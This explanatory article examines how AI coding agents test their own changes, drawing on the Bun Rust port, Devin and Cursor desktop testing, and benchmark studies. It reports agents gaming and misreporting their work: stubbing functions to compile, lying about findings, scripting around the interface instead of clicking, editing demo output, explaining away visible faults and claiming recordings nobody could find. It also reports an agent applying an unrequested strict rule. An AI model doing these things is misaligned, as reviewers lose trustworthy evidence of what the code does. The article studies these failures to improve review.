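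Sumner had Claude write about 50 workflows instead of handing out tasks one by one. Each workflow was a program that took the next item from a list and gave it to a small group of agents. One agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewing agents saw the diff but not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. The first list contained the files to translate, and later ones contained about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests.

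For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output and looked for recurring faults. At one point the agents got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. The instruction applied to every later change, so he didn't have to find and fix each case by hand.

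Sumner couldn't have read the whole port. It added 1,009,272 lines, which would take 420 to 840 hours to read at 20 to 40 lines a minute, and there are only 264 hours in 11 days. The agents also made 6,502 commits, an average of one every two and a half minutes. Sumner writes that he read "a lot of the code" next to the Zig original, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences and enforcing the guide. So he mainly reviewed the process and a sample of its results.

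For the rest he relied heavily on tests that predated the port. Bun's test suite is in TypeScript, a third language, so it could run unchanged against both the old program and the new one. On one Linux system it contained 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million checks. The agents did not skip or delete any tests, and Sumner verified that the tests were really running. He merged the port once the whole suite had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

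That is much better evidence than an agent's tests of its own new feature, because the old program already defined the correct behavior and the agents writing the Rust code hadn't chosen what the tests should expect. Few everyday tasks have such a reference. The shop's foreign delivery fee, for example, has no old version to compare with and no test until somebody writes one.

Even this suite let mistakes through. By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all of them since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In simplified form, one of them was:

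```
Zig:    assert(insertStale(file) == index)
Rust:   debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index)
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. Zig always does this, but Rust leaves the whole line out of the version that users receive. The program therefore never added the file, which broke automatic page refresh during development for some projects. Developers' debug builds kept the line and worked. Someone comparing the Zig and Rust code side by side, as Sumner and his reviewing agents did, could easily take the Rust for a faithful translation.

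## How an agent tests its work on a virtual desktop

Few everyday changes come with an older test suite like the one Sumner relied on, so an agent needs another way to check its work. It can start the program, use the new feature and look at the result, as a developer would by hand. Devin and Cursor's cloud agents do this on a virtual desktop, a graphical desktop in a virtual machine that the agent views through screenshots and controls with mouse and keyboard.

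### One run from start to finish

Suppose Devin has changed the online shop to charge 12 euros for delivery on every order going abroad. After opening the pull request, Devin offers to test the change. Pesok describes how such a test run works.

The virtual machine boots from a snapshot, a saved image of a machine ready to run the program. The developer often has to help prepare the first snapshot. Devin may have to ask her for a password that the shop's server needs, and she can take over the desktop to type a one-time login code. Devin then saves the set-up as a configuration file, which produces the snapshot for every later session.

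Devin reads the source code and writes a test plan before it clicks anything. Here the plan might be to start the shop and log in as a test customer with a 60-euro lamp in the basket. Devin would then choose Belgium at the checkout and look for a 12-euro fee, then switch to France and look for free delivery.

It works through the plan in a loop. The model receives a screenshot and chooses an action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. The harness performs the click and returns a new screenshot, and the model decides whether the page shows the right result and what to do next. Devin can also drag, type, scroll, zoom and wait, and it can start and stop a recording of the screen. It adds notes to the recording as it goes. For the shop, they might read:

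```
SETUP    Logged in as test customer, 60-euro lamp in basket
TEST     Delivery fee for foreign orders
EXPECT   Choosing Belgium changes delivery from 0 to 12 euros
ACTION   Choose Belgium in the country menu
RESULT   Page shows "Delivery: 12 euros"             passed
EXPECT   Choosing France changes delivery back to 0 euros
ACTION   Choose France in the country menu
RESULT   Page shows "Delivery: 0 euros"              passed
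```

Devin marks each check as passed, failed or untested. The developer gets a report with labeled screenshots, and a video with chapters and a list of the checks. Cognition's software shortens the idle time between actions in the video, so even a long run is short enough that she might watch it.

### Cognition's answers to early failures

Early versions of Devin often tested unrelated parts of the product, got lost in the set-up or missed the behavior that the pull request was meant to change. Cognition uses the written plan to keep Devin on task. Devin must base the plan on the source code, because the models otherwise assumed routes through the program that didn't exist.

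By reading the code, the agent also learns what has to be in place before the test can start. The shop might hide foreign delivery behind a feature flag, a setting that switches an unfinished feature on or off. An agent that hasn't read the code would find no country menu at checkout and might spend the rest of the run looking for one. According to Pesok, some of the most ambitious tests needed several services running, particular administrator settings and the right flags before the agent could reach the new behavior.

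An agent that logs in through screenshots has to type an email address, pass through the company's sign-on page and wait for several redirects, and it can go wrong at each step. Cognition moved this work into a script that takes the same steps every time and gives Devin a logged-in browser in seconds. Pesok reports that this dramatically reduced flakiness, where tests pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed the code. When Devin works out another awkward set-up step, it can propose saving that to the repository too. A run that starts from a login script probably won't reveal a broken login form, which is a small drawback.

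The third measure is to have the agent write down the expected result just before each action. Cognition found that Devin "will lie less about its findings" when it does this. Suppose the page shows a fee of 16 euros after the agent chooses Belgium. An agent that hasn't written down an expected fee can reason that the shop adds the 12-euro foreign fee to the usual 4 euros, and mark the check as passed. If it has just written "12 euros", that excuse is harder to make. Pesok compares this to test-driven development, in which programmers write a test before the code that has to pass it.

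The explanation is plausible, but Pesok gives no numbers for how often Devin misreported a result before or after the change. The change also can't help when the expectation is wrong, as when an agent has misread the shop's terms.

### Missed messages and skipped clicks

Pesok names two failures that Cognition was still working on in May 2026. One involves toasts, the small messages that appear in a corner of the screen for a few seconds. If the shop shows "Address saved" for three seconds, a screenshot taken before or after that won't show whether the message appeared. The model may then report a fault that doesn't exist, or treat the save as successful without evidence.

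The other failure is what Pesok calls cheating. The models sometimes run JavaScript inside the page to produce a state that a user would reach by clicking. In the shop, a model could set the country to Belgium with a line of code and watch the fee change to 12 euros. This shows that the calculation works, but the test would pass even if the country menu were missing from the page and no customer could choose Belgium.

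Still, controlling a browser through code has advantages, and a script can press the same buttons as a user. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, compared three ways of looking for faults in 102 AI-generated web apps, all with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7:

- When the model wrote scripts for Playwright, a tool that automates browsers, it found 42.6% of the known faults in the average app.
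- With only a mouse and keyboard it found 32.9%, mainly because it had trouble locating the right spot on the screen.
- When it read the code without running the app it found 35.9%, but only about one in ten of its reports matched a known fault.

So a rule that agents must click like users would catch things like the missing country menu, but it may let other faults through.

### Cursor's version

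Cursor's cloud agents work similarly. According to Cursor's documentation, the developer can take control of an agent's desktop and try the new feature without copying the branch to her own computer. If CI fails afterwards, the agent tries to fix the change, up to ten times per pull request.

Nelle and Robbins give several examples from Cursor's own work. In one, a developer asked an agent to replace the fixed label "Read lints" with one that shows the results of a linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes in code. The new label would read "No linter errors" for a clean file and "Found N errors" otherwise. The agent opened a clean file and a file with several errors, and recorded itself checking the label.

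Those are the two obvious cases, and a reviewer can check them in under a minute. The post doesn't mention a file with exactly one error, where a label that follows the pattern literally would read "Found 1 errors". That fault would be trivial, but it shows that the usefulness of the agent's testing depends heavily on which cases it chooses to try.

In another example, an agent spent 45 minutes walking through Cursor's documentation site, then summarized the features it had tested, including the sidebar, the search, the feedback dialog and the color theme switch. Few people would do this by hand after every change, so even an imperfect walk-through helps. However, Nelle and Robbins don't say whether the agent found any faults or whether anyone looked for faults it had missed, so the example doesn't show how well the agent tests.

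A third agent had to test a page that was still behind a feature flag. It bypassed the flag for the test and restored it before submitting the change. This was a sensible way to reach the page, but the version in the recording differed slightly from the one in the pull request.

More than 30% of Cursor's merged pull requests come from its agents, according to a Cursor figure that Anthropic (2026) repeats in its summary of a talk by Robbins. This figure measures only how much Cursor uses its agents, not how many of those changes turned out to be faulty or how many other pull requests from agents the team rejected. Pesok's report that the number of test runs developers approve each day had more than doubled in a couple of months also measures only use, and Cognition was charging a fifth of its normal price for testing at the time.

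### How many faults such agents find

Neither company's post gives the number of faults its agent catches, but researchers have measured this for similar agents, mostly using precision and recall. Precision is the share of an agent's fault reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the real faults that it reports. If the shop has ten faults and an agent makes eight reports, four of them correct, its precision is 50% and its recall is 40%.

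*WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) tested ten models on 100 web apps that an AI service had built from short instructions. People wrote 1,750 checks for these apps, and the apps failed 448 of them. The models worked in two stages. In the checklist stage, an agent read an app's instruction and listed what to test. In the detection stage, an agent worked through that list in a browser and marked each item as passed or failed.

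OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, but it was only 26.4%. The model found a third of the faults, and about three in four of its reports were false alarms.

The models' checklists were part of the problem because they covered only 60% to 66% of what people had thought to test. They included most of the ordinary functions but only about half of the rules on what an app should refuse to do. For instance, a checklist would include booking a meeting room but not trying to book it twice for the same hour.

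To separate the two stages, Kong and colleagues also gave some models the checklist that people had written. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a family of models trained to operate computers, repeated this version of the test in November with newer models:

| Model | Who wrote the checklist | Precision | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | The model | 25.8% | 33.3% | Kong and colleagues |
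| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The model | 32.1% | 19.7% | Kong and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 | People | 47.0% | 63.4% | Kong and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | People | 61.0% | 47.4% | Kong and colleagues |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | People | 53.0% | 73.8% | *NorthCUA Technical Report* |
| GPT-6 Astra | People | 55.1% | 74.6% | *NorthCUA Technical Report* |
| NorthCUA-Pro | People | 67.8% | 63.7% | *NorthCUA Technical Report* |

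A checklist written by a human nearly doubled GPT-5.1's recall, which is a good reason for developers to write down what they want tested. The newer models found more faults, but the comparison is rough. The two groups of researchers set different limits on the length of a run, and NorthCUA's developers were testing their own model. Even with the checklist, GPT-6 Astra missed a quarter of the faults, and nearly half of its reports were wrong. False alarms waste people's time and may lead an agent to change code that already worked.

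Kong and colleagues describe two common errors in the detection stage. The models often mistook a page that was still loading for a broken one, and they tended to mark an item as passed without clear evidence either way. The second error is more dangerous for a reviewer, because "passed" then means only that the agent noticed nothing wrong. Devin's third label, "untested", would be correct in some of these cases, though the agent may not use it.

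### Better results with complete instructions

One system did far better a month earlier. In *WebTestPilot*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2026) put 100 artificial faults, one for each written requirement the agent had to test, into four established web programs. Their agent, which ran on the older model GPT-4.1, reached 96% precision and 96% recall, while PinATA, an earlier testing agent, reached 26% precision and 69% recall. They also recreated 23 faults that users had reported. WebTestPilot found 22 of them and PinATA found 15.

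Its main idea is that the language model should not make the final judgment. Teoh and colleagues showed five models the same screenshot of a shopping cart, ten times each, asked whether the cart contained only one item, and got seven different answers. Even a model that judges each step correctly 98% of the time would get through a 20-step test without a mistake only 67% of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

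WebTestPilot therefore splits a requirement into steps, each with a condition that must hold beforehand, an action and an expected result. The model turns the condition and the expected result into short pieces of code before it acts. For a customer who adds a light bulb to a basket, the check afterwards might be:

```
assert basket_now.subtotal == basket_before.subtotal + bulb.price
```

The model still has to read the three amounts from the pages, but the computer does the comparison. The comparison also catches faults that don't show in any single screenshot, such as a subtotal that looks reasonable but has gone up by the wrong amount. Like Devin, WebTestPilot states its expectation before it acts. But Teoh and colleagues didn't test that feature separately, so their results don't confirm Cognition's claim about it.

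The 96% also depends on good instructions. Teoh and colleagues assumed that the requirements were complete and listed every action and expected result in the right order, and each artificial fault lay on the route that the requirement described. When they deleted a tenth of the sentences from the requirements, the share of tests in which the agent completed every step fell from 100% to 70%. Few developers write such detailed requirements for an everyday change, so Devin and Cursor's agents usually have to work out for themselves what to test. The models in WebTestBench did this badly.

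### The newest models without a checklist

More recent models do this much better. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GUITAR-Bench*, a study from November, put 95 faults into 20 web apps and gave agents nothing but the running app. The agents saw only screenshots, acted only by mouse and keyboard, and had up to 300 actions per app. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found 69 of the faults, or 72.6%. Wang and colleagues also traced where it lost the others:

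| Stage | Faults left, out of 95 | Faults lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reached the right part of the app | 90 | 5 |
| It did what was needed to trigger the fault | 79 | 11 |
| It recognized the fault and reported it | 69 | 10 |

Navigating an app is thus no longer the main difficulty. Agents missed some faults because these appeared only after an unusual combination of actions. In one app, the "Create" button stopped working once a user typed in the search box, so an agent would notice only if it tried the button during a search.

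In other cases an agent could see the fault on screen but explained it away. One clicked on a contact named Alex John, landed in a chat with Taylor and typed "Hello Taylor!" Another converted 421 into Roman numerals, got CDXX, which is 420, and noted that the converter worked normally. A third saw that a dialog box stayed open after it had created an item, and assumed that the designers wanted to let users create several in a row. Cognition hopes to prevent this kind of rationalizing by having Devin state in advance what it expects. The examples come from agents running in a harness that was simpler than Claude Code and kept the three latest screenshots and some notes.

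The harness made a large difference. In the simpler one, Opus 5.5 found only 42.1% of the faults, mostly because it recognized fewer of those it had triggered. A model's score in one product is therefore weak evidence of how well it will test in another, and these tables don't show how well Devin or Cursor would perform.

Only 31.2% of the reports from Claude Code with Opus 5.5 matched one of the 95 faults, but this understates its precision because the apps also had faults of their own. Wang and colleagues checked 20 of the unmatched reports and found that 11 described real faults. If that small sample is typical, roughly 70% of the agent's reports were correct.

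These agents tested apps that someone else had written. An agent that tests its own change can start from the lines it just edited, which should help it reach and trigger a fault. But it also tests against its own interpretation of what the feature should do, so it may be more likely to miss a wrong result. None of these studies measured which effect is stronger.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues let the same system act as tester and developer. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 received its own correct reports and repaired 67 of the 69 faults. In the other two cases, it fixed the reported problem but made the app behave differently from the original. For example, it had reported that a "Reserve" button on a hotel site did nothing. It made the button scroll down to the list of rooms, while the original button opened the checkout, and a recording of either version would show a working button.

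## What a recording or screenshot establishes

From a recording of a working "Reserve" button, a reviewer learns that one version of the program did one thing once. She has to decide whether the change she is about to merge does what it should. How much the recording helps her depends on five questions:

1. Which exact commit was running? The agent may have changed the code since.
2. Who chose the cases, the agent or somebody else?
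3. What did the run leave untested?
4. Can someone else repeat the run?
5. Could the result have come out as a failure? Free delivery of a 60-euro lamp to France is no evidence that the new foreign fee works, because the old version charged nothing there either.

These questions are an original analysis, not an industry standard, and no study has tested whether reviewers who ask them approve fewer faulty changes.

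### Cursor's plugin page

The questions are easiest to apply to a real case, such as the Cursor agent that bypassed a feature flag. A plugin is an add-on with several components, and a developer wanted each plugin's marketplace page to link every component to its source file on GitHub. The right file depended on the kind of component. A hook, for instance, needed a link to `hooks.json`, while a connection to an outside tool could be defined in either of two files. The developer's prompt also named a plugin from the database company Prisma to test with.

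According to Nelle and Robbins, the agent built the feature, bypassed the flag that hid the page, and recorded itself clicking each of the Prisma plugin's components. Before pushing, it removed the bypass, rebased its work onto the main branch, resolved merge conflicts and squashed its commits into one. So the code it submitted differed from the code in the recording by more than the bypass.

The squash matters least, since it combines commits without altering the files. But it creates a new commit ID, so a recording labeled with the old ID would no longer match any commit in the pull request. The rebase brought in newer code from colleagues, and resolving the conflicts required editing lines again. Removing the bypass was a small edit, but if the agent had left part of it in, everyone would have seen an unfinished page.

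| Question | The recording | A rerun on the final commit |
|---|---|---|
| Which commit was running? | An earlier version, with the flag bypassed | The submitted version |
| Who chose the cases? | The developer chose the plugin and the agent chose the clicks | The same, unless the reviewer adds some |
| What did the run leave untested? | Other plugins, and whether the page stays hidden while the flag is off | Other plugins |
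| Can someone else repeat it? | Only after bypassing the flag again | Yes, by switching the flag on in the normal way |
| Could it have failed? | Yes, a wrong link would have opened the wrong file or an error page | Yes, and damage from the rebase could also show up |

The recording is still decent evidence because it shows that the agent's approach produced working links for a real plugin, which a reviewer could hardly confirm from the diff. A rerun would also show that the links still worked after the rebase. If the agent first opened the page with the flag off, the rerun would show that the bypass was gone too. Neither run would provide much evidence about plugins that define their connections in the other file. Nelle and Robbins don't discuss any of this or mention a second recording.

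### Code that changes after the recording

A required check must pass on the latest commit, and results from earlier commits don't count, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*. Teams can also have GitHub withdraw an approval when a later push changes the diff, as GitHub's *About protected branches* explains. A video in the pull request isn't tied to a commit, so it stays there whatever the agent pushes next.

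Such late changes can be common. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, studied pull requests at Bashi AI, a London startup where agents contributed to most of the work. In under three weeks, GitHub withdrew 106 approvals because the code had changed after the approval. The withdrawals affected 84 of 332 pull requests, about a quarter. In 51 of the 106 cases, a rebase or a forced push had removed the approved commit from the branch's history. Any recording from before those approvals would also have been out of date. Many of the changes were probably harmless, since 29 of them only brought the branch up to date with the main one. Manji advises tying every piece of evidence to a revision and a time.

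What a recording establishes also depends on when the agent makes it. Cursor's agents test before they open a pull request, and they can push more commits later to fix failed checks or answer review comments. According to Devin's *Testing and recordings*, Devin normally records after the pull request exists, CI has passed and it has dealt with any review comments. Its video is therefore more likely to show the final version, although another comment can still lead to changes.

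### Choosing the cases

Devin's instructions call for a minimal test plan built around the "single most important end-to-end flow", with other flows added only for a critical edge case. Devin sends the plan to the developer before the run, so she can easily add a case of her own, such as delivery to Monaco.

The same documentation describes the ideal result as a short video that makes a reviewer think "yep, it works" and merge. That is a sensible goal for a demonstration, which follows the route most likely to work, but a good test also tries routes where the program might break. The documentation calls recordings a quick sanity check and recommends test suites and CI for wider coverage.

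The agent can find out whether a test could have failed by running the same steps on the old version. In the shop, choosing Belgium should show a fee of 0 euros before the change and 12 euros after it. If both versions show 12, the test can't detect the change, and something about the task or the setup is wrong.

### Recordings that another person can run again

A script that produces a video can be run again on another commit, unlike the video itself. *Have your agent record video demos of its work with shot-scraper video* (Willison, 2026) describes a tool that works this way. An agent writes a storyboard, a file that lists what to click, what to type and which text to wait for. The tool follows the storyboard in a browser and records the screen. In Willison's example, GPT-5.5 wrote a storyboard that pastes three rows into a database table and waits for the message "3 rows inserted." Anyone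 with the file can repeat those steps on the final commit, and the run can't get past the last of them unless the message appears.

A reviewer can also read the storyboard to find things the video doesn't show. This storyboard replaces the browser's clipboard with a stand-in, then clicks a copy button and waits for the word "Copied". GPT-5.5 probably did this because automated browsers often restrict the clipboard. But the video would show "Copied" even if copying failed in a customer's browser.

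Four months earlier, Willison had released Showboat, a similar tool for commands, which he describes in *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built* (2026). Showboat runs an agent's commands and records them and their output in a document. He has seen agents cheat by editing the document directly, so the output shown may not be what the command produced. Showboat can rerun the commands and check for differences, which should expose such an edit unless the output changes on every run anyway.

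Repeating a run also helps when a program works only some of the time. At Bashi AI, a reviewer ran an agent's test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in CI. If that test really passes two times in five, and each run is independent, a single recording has a 40% chance of showing a pass. An agent that retries after each failure would have a clean recording within three attempts 78% of the time:

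```
chance of at least one pass in three runs = 1 - 0.6³ = 0.784
```

### What a diff can't show

Recordings and screenshots show things that a reviewer can't get from the code. Suppose a new country menu works correctly but pushes the "Pay" button off the screen on a small phone. The few lines of layout code in the diff look reasonable, and the tests pass because the button still exists. A reviewer would immediately see the fault in a screenshot from a phone-sized window.

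A recording or screenshot can also reveal that the agent misunderstood the task. A colleague who knows the shop's terms might overlook a `>` in the code that should be `>=`, but she would probably notice a 4-euro fee on an order of exactly 50 euros, if the agent recorded that case. Pesok argues that for many changes, trust can't come from the code alone, because developers want to know that somebody or something has run the program. Willison doesn't trust a feature until he has seen it running, even if its tests pass.

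On Cursor's cloud machines, the reviewer can take over the agent's desktop, where the shop is already running with its database and a test customer. She can choose Monaco, add a second lamp, press the browser's "Back" button and see whether the fee is still right. According to Cursor, she can then hand control back and the agent continues working. This takes more of her time than watching the agent's video, but it is much better evidence because she chooses the cases, including ones the agent never tested.

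She still has to find out which version she is trying, since the machine may contain edits that the agent never submitted. Two Git commands help:

```
git status --short     lists changes that are not in any commit
git rev-parse HEAD     prints the ID of the current commit
```

If the first command prints nothing and the second prints the ID of the pull request's latest commit, the tracked files match the submitted ones. The first command would show a code change that bypasses a flag, but not a flag switched on in a settings file that Git ignores. A server that started before the last edit may also still be running the old code.

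### How people review changes with pictures

Some evidence links pictures to closer review of what users see, but it comes from changes written by people. In a November study, *An Empirical Study of Visual Artifacts in Pull Request Descriptions*, Hao, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined 891 merged pull requests with an image, animation or video in the description. They matched each with two pull requests from the same repository that had none of these, but were similar in size and made the same type of change.

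| | With visuals (891) | Without visuals (1,782) |
|---|---|---|
| Review comments, average | 5.89 | 4.13 |
| Reviewers, average | 1.58 | 1.35 |
| Hours to merge, median | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| Hours from first response to merge, median | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Comments on how the program looks or behaves on screen | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Pull requests with a fix to visible output after review | 4.7% | 1.2% |

Pull requests with visuals received 43% more comments and had 17% more reviewers than those without. Total time to merge did not differ significantly. But the two groups' results overlap heavily, and Hao and colleagues rate the differences in comments, reviewers and timing as negligible. Only about 8% of the comments on pull requests with visuals referred to the visual.

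The fixes to visible output are the most interesting result for a reviewer. They occurred in roughly 42 of the 891 pull requests with visuals and 21 of the 1,782 without. In those 42, the visible result still needed correcting even though the author had attached a picture. This doesn't show that the pictures led reviewers to the faults. People attach screenshots mainly to changes that users can see, which have more visible output to correct, and the matching didn't control for this.

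Only 15.9% of the sampled images and 6.8% of the videos showed the program before the change. Without an earlier view, a reviewer can't tell from a picture of a well-aligned menu whether the menu was ever misaligned.

These results don't carry over directly to agents. A person who attaches a screenshot has normally seen the change run and would notice if something else on the page looked wrong. The reviewer of an agent's pull request may be the first person to see the change run. A person also makes some effort to attach a recording, perhaps because the change needs explaining, while an agent may attach one routinely. Either difference could affect how closely reviewers look at the change.

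Hao and colleagues left agents out of the comparison because the repositories contained too few of their pull requests with visuals. They found visuals in 18.3% of agents' pull requests (1,416 of 7,727), against 13.3% of people's. But 55.3% of the agents' visual files were SVGs, a vector graphics format. Of 100 SVGs sampled from people's pull requests, 98 were badges, logos, icons or similar graphics that didn't show the change. Nobody checked the agents' SVGs in the same way, but agents' pull requests with visuals averaged about 14 visual files, compared with 1.5 for people's, which also suggests decoration added automatically. The share of agents' pull requests that show the change could therefore be well below 18.3%.

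The count may also miss some recordings, because Cursor's artifacts appear in GitHub descriptions only if a team turns this on. A Cursor employee confirmed in the forum thread *Cursor cloud agents do not post their screenshots or videos to PR* that in early 2026 they didn't appear there at all. One user in the thread also described agents that reported finishing a recording that nobody could find.

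### Changes that a recording barely touches

A typical recording shows one user going through a few screens and using the software as intended. Faults that depend on several users, hostile input, large amounts of data or precise timing can easily fail to appear.

A recording can miss faults caused by concurrency, which means that several parts of a program run at the same time. Suppose the shop has one lamp left and two customers order it at the same moment. Both orders read a stock of 1 before either reduces it, and the shop sells the lamp twice. A recording of one customer buying the lamp shows the stock going correctly from 1 to 0. Even a recording with two customers might miss the fault, because the order of the steps varies from run to run. *ConCovUp* (2026) points out that ordinary tests run one step at a time, so they don't exercise these interactions. In its experiments, general coding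 agents were also weak at writing tests that do.

Security depends on how code handles input that an ordinary user would never enter. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that imports normal archives correctly but lets a specially made one write files outside the intended folder. They gave six coding agents 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, without mentioning security in the instructions. Depending on the agent, the code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but even the best agent's code was both working and secure in only 25.1%. The tasks came from places where developers had already made security mistakes, so everyday code is probably safer. Still, most of the insecure programs would have looked fine in a recording of normal use.

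A recording can be good evidence that a vulnerability exists. One of Cursor's agents built a web page that stole text from the clipboard, then recorded the whole attack. A video of a failed attack would be much weaker evidence of safety, since another attack might succeed.

In a data migration, which moves existing data into a new structure, there may be too much data for a recording to show. If the shop moves 40,000 customer accounts, a recording might show two of them. *AptMQL-Bench* (2026) describes how an agent moving data between two kinds of database may overlook some columns of a wide table, or decide that a whole table is obsolete and leave it out. The remaining pages could still look normal. The paper's remedy is a script that searches the new database for every value in the old one and flags those without a match. The agent writes that script too, but the script checks against the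 old data, which the agent didn't make up.

Establishing a program's performance takes repeated measurements under controlled conditions, because speed varies with the machine and whatever else is running on it. Speed also depends on the workload, so a search that is fast with the 20 products in a test database may be slow with 50,000. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, compared 1,130 pull requests in which agents aimed to improve performance with 1,130 by people. Agents relied on benchmarks less often than people did (46.1% against 57.2%). Among the pull requests that reported any validation, about half in each group gave no performance figure.

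Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, reran 30 merged performance fixes written by agents. Eighteen met the study's criterion for delivering the promised improvement, and three improved performance by less than the agent had claimed. The other nine produced no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that the tests hadn't covered. A video would have been a poor way to find the fixes that left the program slow, particularly a video from Devin, whose software shortens the idle time between actions. A customer might wait eight seconds for a checkout page that appears almost at once in the reviewer's video.

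## Why passing its own tests is weak evidence that a change is correct

Automated tests can check many things a recording can't, such as a thousand simultaneous orders or strange input from an attacker. They are also quick, so an agent can run them after every edit, and many agents write new tests along with their code. The reviewer then gets a pull request whose tests all pass, but how much she can conclude from that depends on where the tests' expected results came from.

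### One misreading in both the code and the test

Suppose the online shop's terms let customers return an item within 14 days of delivery. An agent that has to build the return form takes this to mean 14 days from the order, and writes:

```
def can_return(order, today):
    return (today - order.ordered_on).days <= 14

def test_return_window():
    order = Order(ordered_on=date(2026, 3, 1),
                  delivered_on=date(2026, 3, 6))
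    assert can_return(order, date(2026, 3, 15))
    assert not can_return(order, date(2026, 3, 16))
```

The item arrives on 6 March, so the customer has until 20 March to return it. But the last line of the test checks that the program refuses a return on 16 March, and the test passes because the program does refuse it.

This test is careful by the usual standards, since it runs every line of the function and tries a date on each side of the limit. But a hundred more tests from the same agent would probably count from the order date too, and rerunning them in CI wouldn't change the result.

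The test's date is well chosen. A correct program would accept the return on 16 March and this one refuses it, so the test does what researchers call *triggering* the fault. To *detect* the fault, the test would also have to fail, but it passes because its expected result is wrong.

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between triggering a fault and detecting it. They collected 6,066 faulty programs written by five language models, choosing faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests exposed, and had a model write tests for these programs. The tests triggered 32% to 39% of the faults on average, depending on how the researchers selected them, but detected only 1% to 2%. When the researchers hid the faulty code and had a model work out the expected results from the task description, detection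 rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average.

Hamidi and colleagues deliberately chose faults that are hard for tests to catch. They set aside 43,272 others because almost any test would reveal them, so an agent's tests probably do catch many ordinary mistakes. The faults that remain when a reviewer opens the pull request are more likely to be the ones that tests miss.

### Writing the tests before or after the code

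An agent often writes its code first, so the model has that code in its input when it writes the tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) examines whether this order matters. The researchers took short programming tasks from three public collections, with a description, a correct solution and tests for each task. Five models wrote ten solutions to every task: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. The researchers kept only solutions that ran but gave wrong results. They dropped any that failed more than half of the task's tests and, for each task, chose the one that failed the fewest.

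The models then wrote tests in two settings. In one, the conversation contained the task description and the faulty program, as if the model had just written the program. In the other, a fresh conversation contained only the task description. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. The models detected about 14% of the faults when they could see the faulty program and 25% when they couldn't. All five models did better without it, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

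A model given both the description and the code seems to base its tests mainly on the code. In a further comparison, the fault detection rate was 13.2 points higher for tests based on the description alone than for tests based on both. Tests based on the code alone scored only 1.9 points lower than tests based on both.

Konstantinou and colleagues couldn't close the gap by prompting the models to reason step by step before writing tests or to question their tests afterwards. When prompted to question its tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 but still detected fewer faults than it did from the description alone. Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, doesn't explain the gap, because it was above 95% for every model in both the setting with 14% detection and the one with 25%. High coverage in a pull request is therefore little evidence that the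 tests' expected results are right.

The tasks were short, most of the models were small, and the faults were deliberately hard to find, so neither percentage estimates how often a current coding agent's tests catch its mistakes. The comparison between the two settings is more informative, and fits the explanation that errors pass from the code into the tests. But even the tests written without the code missed three faults in four. A model that misreads the shop's terms while coding can misread them again when writing tests in a fresh conversation.

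### Tests that try only what the author had in mind

An agent can also test for a requirement that nobody meant to set. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a series of tasks in small web programs and, in some runs, a one-page file of general coding rules. Under one rule, the program had to require an idempotency key for requests that a client may send twice, such as payments. The key is a code sent with a request so that repeating the request has no further effect. OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6.1 Sol, also applied this rule to requests that the tasks hadn't mentioned.

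Codex CLI's own tests passed, but many of Dhuri's hidden tests failed because they followed the task descriptions and never sent a key. In 11 of 504 steps, an agent reported that it had finished although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. All 11 steps involved Codex CLI with the rules file, and they came from only four programs because later steps built on the mistake in the first. With the file, Codex CLI's average score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents lost less than 2.5 points.

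Codex CLI's reading of the task was defensible. The same file told agents to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement, although it also told them to do exactly what each task asked. Codex CLI also reported accurately that its tests had passed, but those tests couldn't show that it had understood the task differently from the person who set it.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when agents wrote verifiers, programs that accept or reject any proposed solution to a task. The agents could test their verifiers on solutions they made up. The researchers then ran the verifiers on 4,993 other solutions to 222 tasks. All 19 models were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. Even GPT-6 Astra, which did best overall, accepted only 67.4% of the right solutions but rejected 94.6% of the wrong ones.

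Yin and colleagues read 16 of the faulty verifiers, along with the records of how the agents had tested them. In eight cases they found what they call confirmatory self-testing, where the agent tries only solutions that its verifier already allows. In one task, which was to fix a bug in Django, the agent tried its verifier on a repair in `query.py`, and the verifier accepted it. But the verifier rejected repairs in files named `__init__.py`, which the task permitted. The agent never tried such a repair, and more trials with `query.py` would not have revealed the error.

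In the other eight cases, the agent submitted the verifier without ever getting it to accept a correct solution, and said so in its final message. The researchers picked all 16 cases to explain known failures, so the cases don't show how common either problem is.

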